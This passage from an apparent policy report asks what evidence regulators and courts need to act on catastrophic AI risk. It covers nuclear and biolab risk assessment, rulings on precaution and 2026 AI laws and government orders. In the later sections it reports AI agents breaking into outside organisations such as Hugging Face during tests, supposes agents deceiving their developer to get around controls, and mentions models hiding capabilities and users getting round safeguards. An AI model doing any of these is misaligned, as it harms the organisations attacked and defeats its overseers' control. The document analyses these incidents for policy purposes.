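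The agency also changed how it collected expert opinion. For its next major study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), which covers five power plants, it questioned experts through a formal, documented procedure. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes this procedure as a response to the Lewis review and to later criticism of a draft. The procedure allowed a full analysis of uncertainty, which the 1975 study had lacked. The NRC published a first draft of the report for public comment in 1987, changed the analysis substantially, and put a second draft through two peer reviews, one organised by the American Nuclear Society. Expert elicitation remains part of nuclear regulation. In *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, Xing and Morrow (2024) advise NRC staff on using it where data are sparse or a problem is too complex to model accurately.

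The risk models that SaferAI and Righetti built for AI belong to the same family, since they also divide a feared event into steps and multiply the estimates for each step, but they have much less data to draw on. A reactor analyst can look up how often a valve sticks, but nobody has a comparable record of how many people would try to start an epidemic if it became easier. Where data were inadequate, Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to map the ways an accident could happen and state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to give more than upper or lower bounds for what they could not quantify. On that advice, a risk model would be more useful for deciding which safeguard to strengthen than for declaring an AI model safe.

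According to Wellock, the method later succeeded partly because analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could concentrate on making them safer. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, AI companies now assess the dangers of products that they also want the public to accept.

### A laboratory that waited for a better risk assessment

An inadequate risk assessment helped delay the most dangerous work at a finished Boston laboratory by about nine years. Boston University used money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to build the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories in a densely populated part of the city. The building included rooms at biosafety level 4, the strictest level of containment, for research on viruses such as Ebola. Residents went to court to stop the project.

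Nobody could release a virus to see how far it would spread, so the planners relied on scenarios. The worst case in the state's environmental review was an escape of anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person. In 2006 a state judge ruled that approving the review had been arbitrary because the review considered neither the release of a contagious germ nor a site outside the crowded city. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld that decision in December 2007.

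In November 2007 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had reached a similar view of a separate draft assessment by the NIH. The committee called it "not sound and credible", partly because the draft had not properly developed the worst cases.

The NIH then commissioned a much larger study, which modelled accidents with 13 pathogens at an urban, a suburban and a rural site. It concluded in 2012 that the risk to the public was very low at all three. A federal judge accepted the assessment in 2013, and the city's health authority approved level 4 research in December 2017.

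Environmental law required the government to examine the hazards and the alternatives before approving the laboratory, but neither side had to prove how dangerous it was. The residents won the early rulings by pointing out what the review had left out. A judge can recognise such an omission without being a virologist, so a duty to examine a hazard is easier to enforce than a duty to keep it below some level. However, an agency can fulfil the duty to examine and still reach the wrong conclusion.

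Because of the delay, the laboratory could not work with live Ebola virus during the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. The later assessment agreed with the earlier ones that the risk was low, but it also took contagious diseases into account, which the residents had been entitled to from the start. Most of the harm came from doing the assessment badly the first time, which left the university with a finished building that it was only partly allowed to use.

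### Three courts on acting before proof

A drug company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. When a substance is already in use, the government usually has to justify restricting it, and courts have differed on how much evidence the government needs. Three rulings are especially useful comparisons because each dealt with a suspected danger that science had not fully established.

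| Ruling | Law | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, federal appeals court in Washington, 1976 | Clean Air Act, on fuel additives that "will endanger" public health | Ordered cuts in the lead content of petrol | Upheld |
| The Benzene case, US Supreme Court, 1980 | Occupational Safety and Health Act, on standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe work | Cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 | Struck down |
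| *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, EU Court of First Instance, 2002 | EU law on additives in animal feed, read with the precautionary principle | Banned an antibiotic used to make animals grow faster | Upheld |

In the lead case, manufacturers argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed proof that lead from car exhausts had harmed people. Such proof was hard to find because people also take in lead from food, water and paint. The judges held, by five votes to four, that "endanger" in the law means to create a risk, so the agency did not have to wait for the injuries the law was meant to prevent. It could draw on trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections, and it could consider what exhaust fumes added to the lead already in people's bodies. The court did not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but it ruled out guesses and hunches. Congress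 later endorsed this approach by replacing "will endanger" with wording that covers dangers the agency can reasonably anticipate.

The court also said that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can justify action, and so can a large chance of a lesser one. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm of size H that has probability p, it is worth taking when pH > C, or p > C/H. If the harm is a thousand times the cost, a probability above 0.1% is enough. Waiting until the harm is more likely than not makes sense only if the harm is at most twice the cost.

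Without limits, this reasoning would justify almost anything, because someone who imagines a large enough disaster can make pH exceed any cost, however poor the evidence for p. The other two courts set limits that help prevent this.

The Benzene case, formally *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, concerned a chemical known to cause leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumed that no level was safe and set the lowest limit it considered feasible, without first establishing how dangerous the old limit was. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices concluded that OSHA must first show that a workplace is at least more likely than not to present a significant risk. A fifth justice voted against the limit on other grounds.

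OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, not that any given worker would probably get cancer. The leading opinion suggested that a reasonable person might well regard a 1 in 1,000 chance of death as significant. The agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions when interpreting the data. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that this still made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. The ruling led to a better-supported rule, but it also delayed the limit by seven years.

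The European court had to decide a case in which scientific advisers and politicians disagreed. Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed. Danish authorities feared that bacteria in treated animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines less effective. An experiment in live rats showed that such a transfer could happen. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition still advised that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned it despite this advice.

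The court upheld the ban. It held that governments could act before the reality and extent of a risk had been fully demonstrated, and could depart from their advisers' opinion if they gave scientific reasons of comparable weight. They could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one based on conjecture without scientific support. Nor could they require a company to prove that its product carried no risk at all, since no one could prove that. The judges left scientists to assess the risk and political authorities to decide how much risk the public should have to accept.

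These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the judges were interpreting different laws. All three courts required more than a mere possibility of harm, but not proof that people had already been harmed. How much evidence each court required within that range depended largely on the wording of the law.

These differences could decide a case about AI. Suppose a regulator had relied only on Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make known weapons. Under a law like the one in the Benzene case, the regulator would probably have lost, because failing to rule out a risk does not show that a significant one probably exists. It would have had a better chance under the European test, because test scores and trials of written plans are scientific data, but it would still have had to explain how they related to real attacks. The reasoning in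 the lead case would have helped the regulator most, because an epidemic could kill so many people.

The regulator's evidence would still have been weaker than in any of the three cases. Doctors had treated lead poisoning and leukaemia caused by benzene, and had seen infections that antibiotics no longer cured. The doubt was about how much harm a particular use or level caused. With AI and biological weapons, nobody has yet documented an attack that would have failed without a model's help.

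### Should AI rules wait for evidence?

The debate over how much proof AI policy needs became prominent in 2024, when California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Five days earlier, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) had argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of existing technology such as search engines.

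Some people in industry went further. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an online version of a paper by critics of this approach, quotes Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted governments to leave existing rules alone until they understood the marginal risks. Bommasani and colleagues did propose action, including more transparency, monitoring of harm after release, an early-warning system and possibly a public register of capable models.

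The best argument for their position is that a rule based on a mistaken idea of the danger can itself do harm. Existing restrictions hinder some legitimate researchers and defenders. Experts' warnings have also been an unreliable guide to uplift. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish the Active Site tasks, so a binding rule based on their forecast would have been mistaken. Legislators rarely repeal rules as fast as the technology changes. Measuring marginal risk also helps direct protection to the right place. If a model adds little to what people can find online, checking orders for synthetic DNA may do more good than restricting the model.

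Bommasani and colleagues ask for evidence that may never arrive in time. The Active Site trial's main result was inconclusive, and the models it tested were out of date by the time the results appeared. If a regulator has to wait for a conclusive trial of each model, companies will have replaced the model before the trial ends. Bommasani and colleagues also did not say how strong evidence must be to meet a high standard, or which policies count as highly committal, so an opponent of almost any rule could claim that it fails their test.

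In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspect that demands for evidence will often delay action. They describe how companies and their allies resisted rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and fossil fuels by insisting for years that the science was too uncertain to justify action. In 1965, a doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

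The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it does not show that the demand is wrong for AI. By 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that was already strong, whereas much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons is missing. Green's "always" also goes too far, because whether a demand for proof favours industry or the public depends on who has to supply it. The FDA demands proof from companies that want to sell drugs, which delays the product rather than the protection.

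Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 co-authors had undisclosed links to technology companies. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers should have had that information, but it does not weaken the argument about marginal risk.

Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is that if governments wait for evidence before imposing any duties, the evidence may never appear. Companies hold much of what outsiders would need to know and choose what to publish. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might later use the document in court. A company that investigates a hazard may therefore end up worse off than one that does not, and waiting leaves this incentive in place. Problems that are hard to measure or have no precedent will be neglected most.

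To get round this, they distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

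They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. One proposal would let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors, which would penalise companies that keep worse records. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the UK only one, a government institute that tests models. No jurisdiction they examined had adopted the proposal to let courts compare records.

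The incidents of 2026 support much of this argument. Anthropic found its intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and the Australian government learned of its breach months late. A duty to look for such incidents and report them promptly would probably have produced the evidence sooner, and it would not have required anyone to agree first on how dangerous the models were.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the costs of process rules as practically negligible. Filling in a registration form costs little, but a thorough assessment of biological risk needs specialists and perhaps a laboratory, which a small developer may not be able to afford. Publishing the results can also reveal dangerous information, which Casper and colleagues partly address by proposing that the public see redacted documents and governments see everything. Process rules also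 cannot produce some kinds of evidence, such as how many people would attempt an attack, which a regulator could not learn from any form of disclosure.

### The evidence dilemma

Both camps helped to write the best-known statement of the problem, which appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Bommasani and Casper were both in its writing group. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act too early, they risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The report makes no policy recommendations.

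The wording has changed since the first edition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group that Newsom convened after vetoing the bill, quotes the earlier version, which said that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary" and that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if abilities improved suddenly. The 2026 edition adds that early action can be harmful and, in its summary, that it can entrench measures that do not work. Its statement of the dilemma no longer warns that waiting might make mitigation impossible. The newer version therefore puts somewhat more weight on the harm of acting too early, although it still presents both errors as serious.

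The two sides largely agree on a third option, which is to make rules that produce evidence. By July 2025 all 17 researchers who wrote the 2024 article, together with three others, had moved closer to Casper and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presents their new position, including that governments should help scientists form a consensus. They also wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. The California report likewise accepts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, so governments need not wait for observed harm.

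Casper and colleagues had already conceded that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule. The remaining dispute is mostly about how soon to impose duties to disclose and test. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues wanted more research first on which models these duties should cover, because they saw no solid evidence for existing thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Casper and colleagues would use those thresholds now for process rules, since a badly placed one would mainly cause some unnecessary paperwork. They have the better argument for rules that only require information, because a government can correct the threshold later with what it learns.

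Neither side has a full answer for a model that might enable an irreversible catastrophe while the evidence is still coming in. Disclosure alone would not stop its release, and a high standard of proof would probably not be met in time. Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Developers' capability thresholds already work roughly like this, and the blueprint would share their main weakness, which is that the response may depend on a finding that no safe experiment can establish. Governments would then still have to decide what to do when the result is inconclusive, and whether the developer or the public should bear the risk in the meantime.

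## What evidence do AI laws ask for, and what have regulators acted on?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess the risk of catastrophe, and none of these laws requires anyone to wait for proof of harm before acting. The EU's rules explicitly accept uplift studies and most other kinds of indirect evidence. So far, however, officials have acted mainly on other grounds. The EU sent its first enforcement questions to Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies' AI agents had broken into outside organisations. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline, and the government published neither the order nor the evidence for it.

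### What the EU accepts as an evaluation

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm on a large scale. It presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", a standard that leaves much of the choice of method open.

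The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds detail by giving examples of suitable methods, including benchmarks, task-based tests, simulations, "human uplift studies" and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials", since a company may not be permitted to see the most relevant information about weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must also gather information from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases and interviews with experts.

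Because these methods are only examples, no developer has to run an uplift study. A developer could rely on benchmarks that met the Code's standards of rigour, which are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.

However, documenting a difference does not show that it is unimportant. A company could record that its virology questions involve no laboratory work and still not know how well the scores predict laboratory success. The Code's requirement is much weaker than the test Vaccaro and colleagues propose for proxies, but it may be the most that anyone can enforce in biology.

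The Code is stricter about low scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule that developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities. They must also minimise the risk that the model is hiding its ability, and match the effort that likely attackers could manage. They might give the model better tools, more computing time or further training. A company that tested a model with poor software and reported a reassuring score would not meet this standard.

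The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but it also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. Companies need not follow the Code if they can show in another way that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code.

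### A counterfactual baseline in California law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion (Goodwin, a law firm, 2025). The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without "meaningful human oversight".

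The law excludes risks from information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI foundation model. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis. It works as a counterfactual baseline closely resembling the one in the Active Site trial, where the comparison group could use the internet but no AI.

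Other AI models do not count as public sources, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers. The law is stricter here than Anthropic's baseline, under which a model is excused if it only matches the best AI of 2023.

The exemption also covers only information. In the Active Site trial, many volunteers needed advice on which pieces of DNA to use. The underlying facts were public, but advice tailored to one person's problem might not be available elsewhere in a similar form, and a court could well decide that the exemption does not cover it. If so, a test of textbook knowledge would be poor evidence of the kind of risk the law covers, and a test of troubleshooting would be better.

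The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a new model. Its stated intent is "to create more transparency". It does not require developers to prove that their models are safe, and it gives the state no power to block a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes making a false statement about catastrophic risk. In a dispute, the state would therefore mostly have to show that a company had broken its own published rules. That is far easier than showing that a model could help someone make a weapon, but a company can comply by following a weak framework.

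Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. According to the Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if they deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Developers will therefore not have to report some near misses, even though these are among the few sources of direct evidence about these hazards.

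### New York drops a ban

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and follows California's approach of published frameworks and reports. Its reporting rule is stricter than California's, and developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

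Without the ban, New York's courts will probably not have to decide how much risk is unreasonable. Under the original wording, a judge would have had to decide whether a model could be released using the same inconclusive trials and ambiguous scores as everyone else. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on the newer kind of rule, which mainly requires companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such rules surely appeal partly because legislators can agree on them without agreeing on how dangerous the models are.

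### Two decisions from 2024

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier, stronger California bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that these criteria were a poor guide to danger because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, and he did not ask for proof that a model had already hurt someone.

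The objection has some force, since computing power measures the effort put into training a model rather than the model's ability. But it is a better argument for covering additional models than for leaving the largest ones without a rule. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still uses the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The biggest change was in what the law required of developers, which suggests that how demanding those duties were mattered more to the veto than how good the threshold was. Large technology companies, investors and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed SB 1047. The veto message cannot show how much their opposition influenced the decision, and it does not specify any test result that would have changed it.

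The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had to advise on whether to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The report concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect more evidence, monitor the risks and be ready to act.

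This was a reasonable reading of the research at the time, because the controlled studies by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant gain from using a model. But it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a restriction, even though developers cannot undo an open-weight release. The policy could work only if government evaluators noticed a dangerous change in ability before a developer released the weights.

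### Government testers without a veto

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of this testing, but neither can block a release. Their results lead to changes only if a company or another part of government acts on them.

Companies sometimes act on the results of government tests. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one business day. The UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These are clear examples of government tests changing a product. They concern safeguards because a tester who gets past a filter has proved that it can fail, whereas a tester who sees a high score in virology still has to infer what an attacker could do with the model.

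It is harder to find a release decision that rested on a government's findings. The UK institute's results on OpenAI's Astra models are the strongest published evidence from any government about a dangerous capability. They confirmed OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber danger, but they appeared in November 2026, more than two months after OpenAI had made that classification and released the model.

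The American centre now publishes less. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on the abilities of leading models. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. These reports don't show that anyone has altered a result. But the White House also negotiates with AI companies over their releases, so outsiders have less reason to trust a tester that answers to it, particularly if they cannot read the tester's reports.

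The White House also wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute could examine them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute still tested GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn, but its access depends on companies' consent. A model may therefore be missing from its published results for diplomatic reasons, and its absence is not evidence about its safety.

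### Washington's interventions of June 2026

At the start of June 2026, American policy officially relied on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order under which companies could give security agencies early access to their most capable cyber models. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

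Within days, the Commerce Department acted against two models already on sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the government told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to ensure it complied.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the department tell a company by private letter that the company needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters for exports of chips to China, but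 never so broadly. The procedure is quick and does not require the government to publish evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether it had any.

Only Anthropic has given an account of the government's reasons for the order. It said the government was worried about reported ways of getting round the models' safeguards. It described these weaknesses as minor and common to other companies' models, though it had an obvious interest in calling them minor. If its account is right, the order did little for safety, because a determined person could have used a competitor's model instead. The government may have known of something more serious and had good reason to keep the method secret, but that would not explain why it also withheld the legal basis.

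Just Security mentions speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk that February. A political motive is possible given the timing, but the public record does not establish one.

Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company. OpenAI limited the model to about 20 approved organisations. According to Quartz (2026), two White House offices made the request because the government wanted to test the security of new models before they became widely available. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

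Officials treated not having tested GPT-5.6 as reason enough to delay its release, without claiming to know that it was dangerous. In practice, the developer had to wait until the government was satisfied. This resembles a licensing system, although the executive order had promised not to create one. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI's executives said at a briefing that week that the voluntary process described in the order did not yet exist.

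On the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned a few days later, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Officials might have relented because Anthropic had fixed the safeguards, because tests had reassured them, or because the two sides had reached a deal. Their decision would have been based on evidence only in the first two cases.

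Demonstrated capabilities probably did influence officials' general change of attitude. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented cyber capabilities. The administration had spent the previous months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks. This timing fits the idea that a striking test result persuaded officials to take those risks seriously, though no published result explains why they restricted one model and released another.

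The rules now guiding these decisions are also secret. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. A developer inside the process may know what result would lead to a restriction, but competitors, independent scientists and the public do not, so they cannot check whether the government treats similar models alike.

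### Europe's questions about the agents

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Under the Act, it can require a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. A concern is much less than proof of harm, but because it must be substantiated, it should exclude the purely hypothetical risks that the European court rejected in the Pfizer case.

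The Commission has started with the easiest of these powers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

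*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could follow in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

In this case, incidents seem to have influenced regulators more than any benchmark did. The reported investigations concern the two companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems, and the questions are about containment and monitoring. The AI Office might have asked some of them anyway, since Virkkunen said the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. But the incidents are unusually good evidence about containment and monitoring. The Commission has to establish what precautions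 the companies took, rather than estimate what a model could do in the hands of a terrorist, and much of that information is in the companies' own published accounts.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that it therefore does not cover either incident, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

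The Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent loose on the internet is in the real world, whatever its developer intended. The companies could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and that they had planned closed tests. Their position would be strongest for the internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to put it on the market. It would be weaker for any model already on sale in Europe at the time. If the exemption does cover these tests, the Commission will have the least authority over the tests that have produced the clearest evidence of danger.

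### What three American bills would require before a model is blocked

The United States has no comparable federal law, but six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore keep its pledge even if no auditor had reached a conclusion.

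Three bills before Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would go further and let the government block a dangerous model. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in who would test a model and what could stop its release.

| Bill | Who would test the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | A government decision that the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards to measure it against |
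| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The lack of government approval, which every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the company | Failure to meet the government's safety standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary that the model is unacceptably dangerous |

These differences matter most when the evidence is inconclusive. The invented trial of novices, for example, could not show with 95% confidence whether the gain from AI was above or below a limit of 10 percentage points. The developer would need permission to release the model under the MONITOR Act, so the model would stay unreleased if the regulator required 95% confidence that the gain was below the limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to justify stopping the model, so it would probably go on sale.

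The result under the SAFE AI Act would depend on how the regulator worded its standards. The regulator would block the model if developers had to demonstrate a gain below 10 points, but would allow it if the standards only prohibited models with a demonstrated gain above 10. The result under the MONITOR Act would also depend partly on wording. A licensing regulator that approved any model with a passing benchmark score would stop very few models.

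Government evaluators inside the company could test models before the company used them internally, which would solve a problem that the other two bills only partly address. Several of the 2026 incidents involved models at that stage. Independent organisations might be as skilled, but the bill would need to guarantee them the same access, and someone other than the company whose model they were judging would need to pay them.

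None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California's baseline could survive alongside a different federal one. A developer might then have to show in one report that its model added little to what people could find without AI, and in another that it met a fixed federal standard. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

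Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, but the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately. For more than a year, the government could halt models without having written the standards for judging them. Any order in that period would rest on the Secretary's own reading of the available evidence, much as the order against Anthropic did in June 2026. Whether such an order persuaded anyone outside the government would depend largely on whether the Secretary published the reasons for it.

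## How have courts treated evidence of catastrophic AI risk?

By early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on an uplift study or a capability threshold, but the dangers of AI had come up in other cases. One judge decided which of an expert's warnings a jury could hear. Two courts disagreed about whether the American government could treat Anthropic as a security risk, and others have yet to rule on requests to stop companies from building stronger models. Older cases about a particle accelerator and a nuclear plant also suggest how courts might treat indirect evidence.

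### Getting the evidence in

Evidence must be relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. A US federal judge can still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Estimates of the probability of human extinction are obvious candidates for exclusion, because they could frighten jurors whatever the case is about.

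Expert testimony must also be reliable. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have assessed an expert's method rather than whether the conclusion is right, asking whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field accepts it.

The Active Site trial would probably pass, because its researchers assigned volunteers at random and fixed their main outcome in advance. It would be harder to defend an expert's use of the trial to predict what an attacker could do. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts linked an electrician's lung cancer to industrial chemicals, relying partly on studies of mice injected with huge doses. The Supreme Court let the trial judge exclude their testimony, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The gap between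 students doing harmless tasks and a secret weapons project is also wide, and little evidence connects the two.

In a claim for damages, the size of the uplift would matter too. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges held that statistics alone could not show that a morning-sickness drug had probably caused a birth defect unless the drug more than doubled the risk. By the same arithmetic, if U is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, the share of successes with AI that would not have happened without it is 1 − 1/U. This assumes that AI never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded alone.

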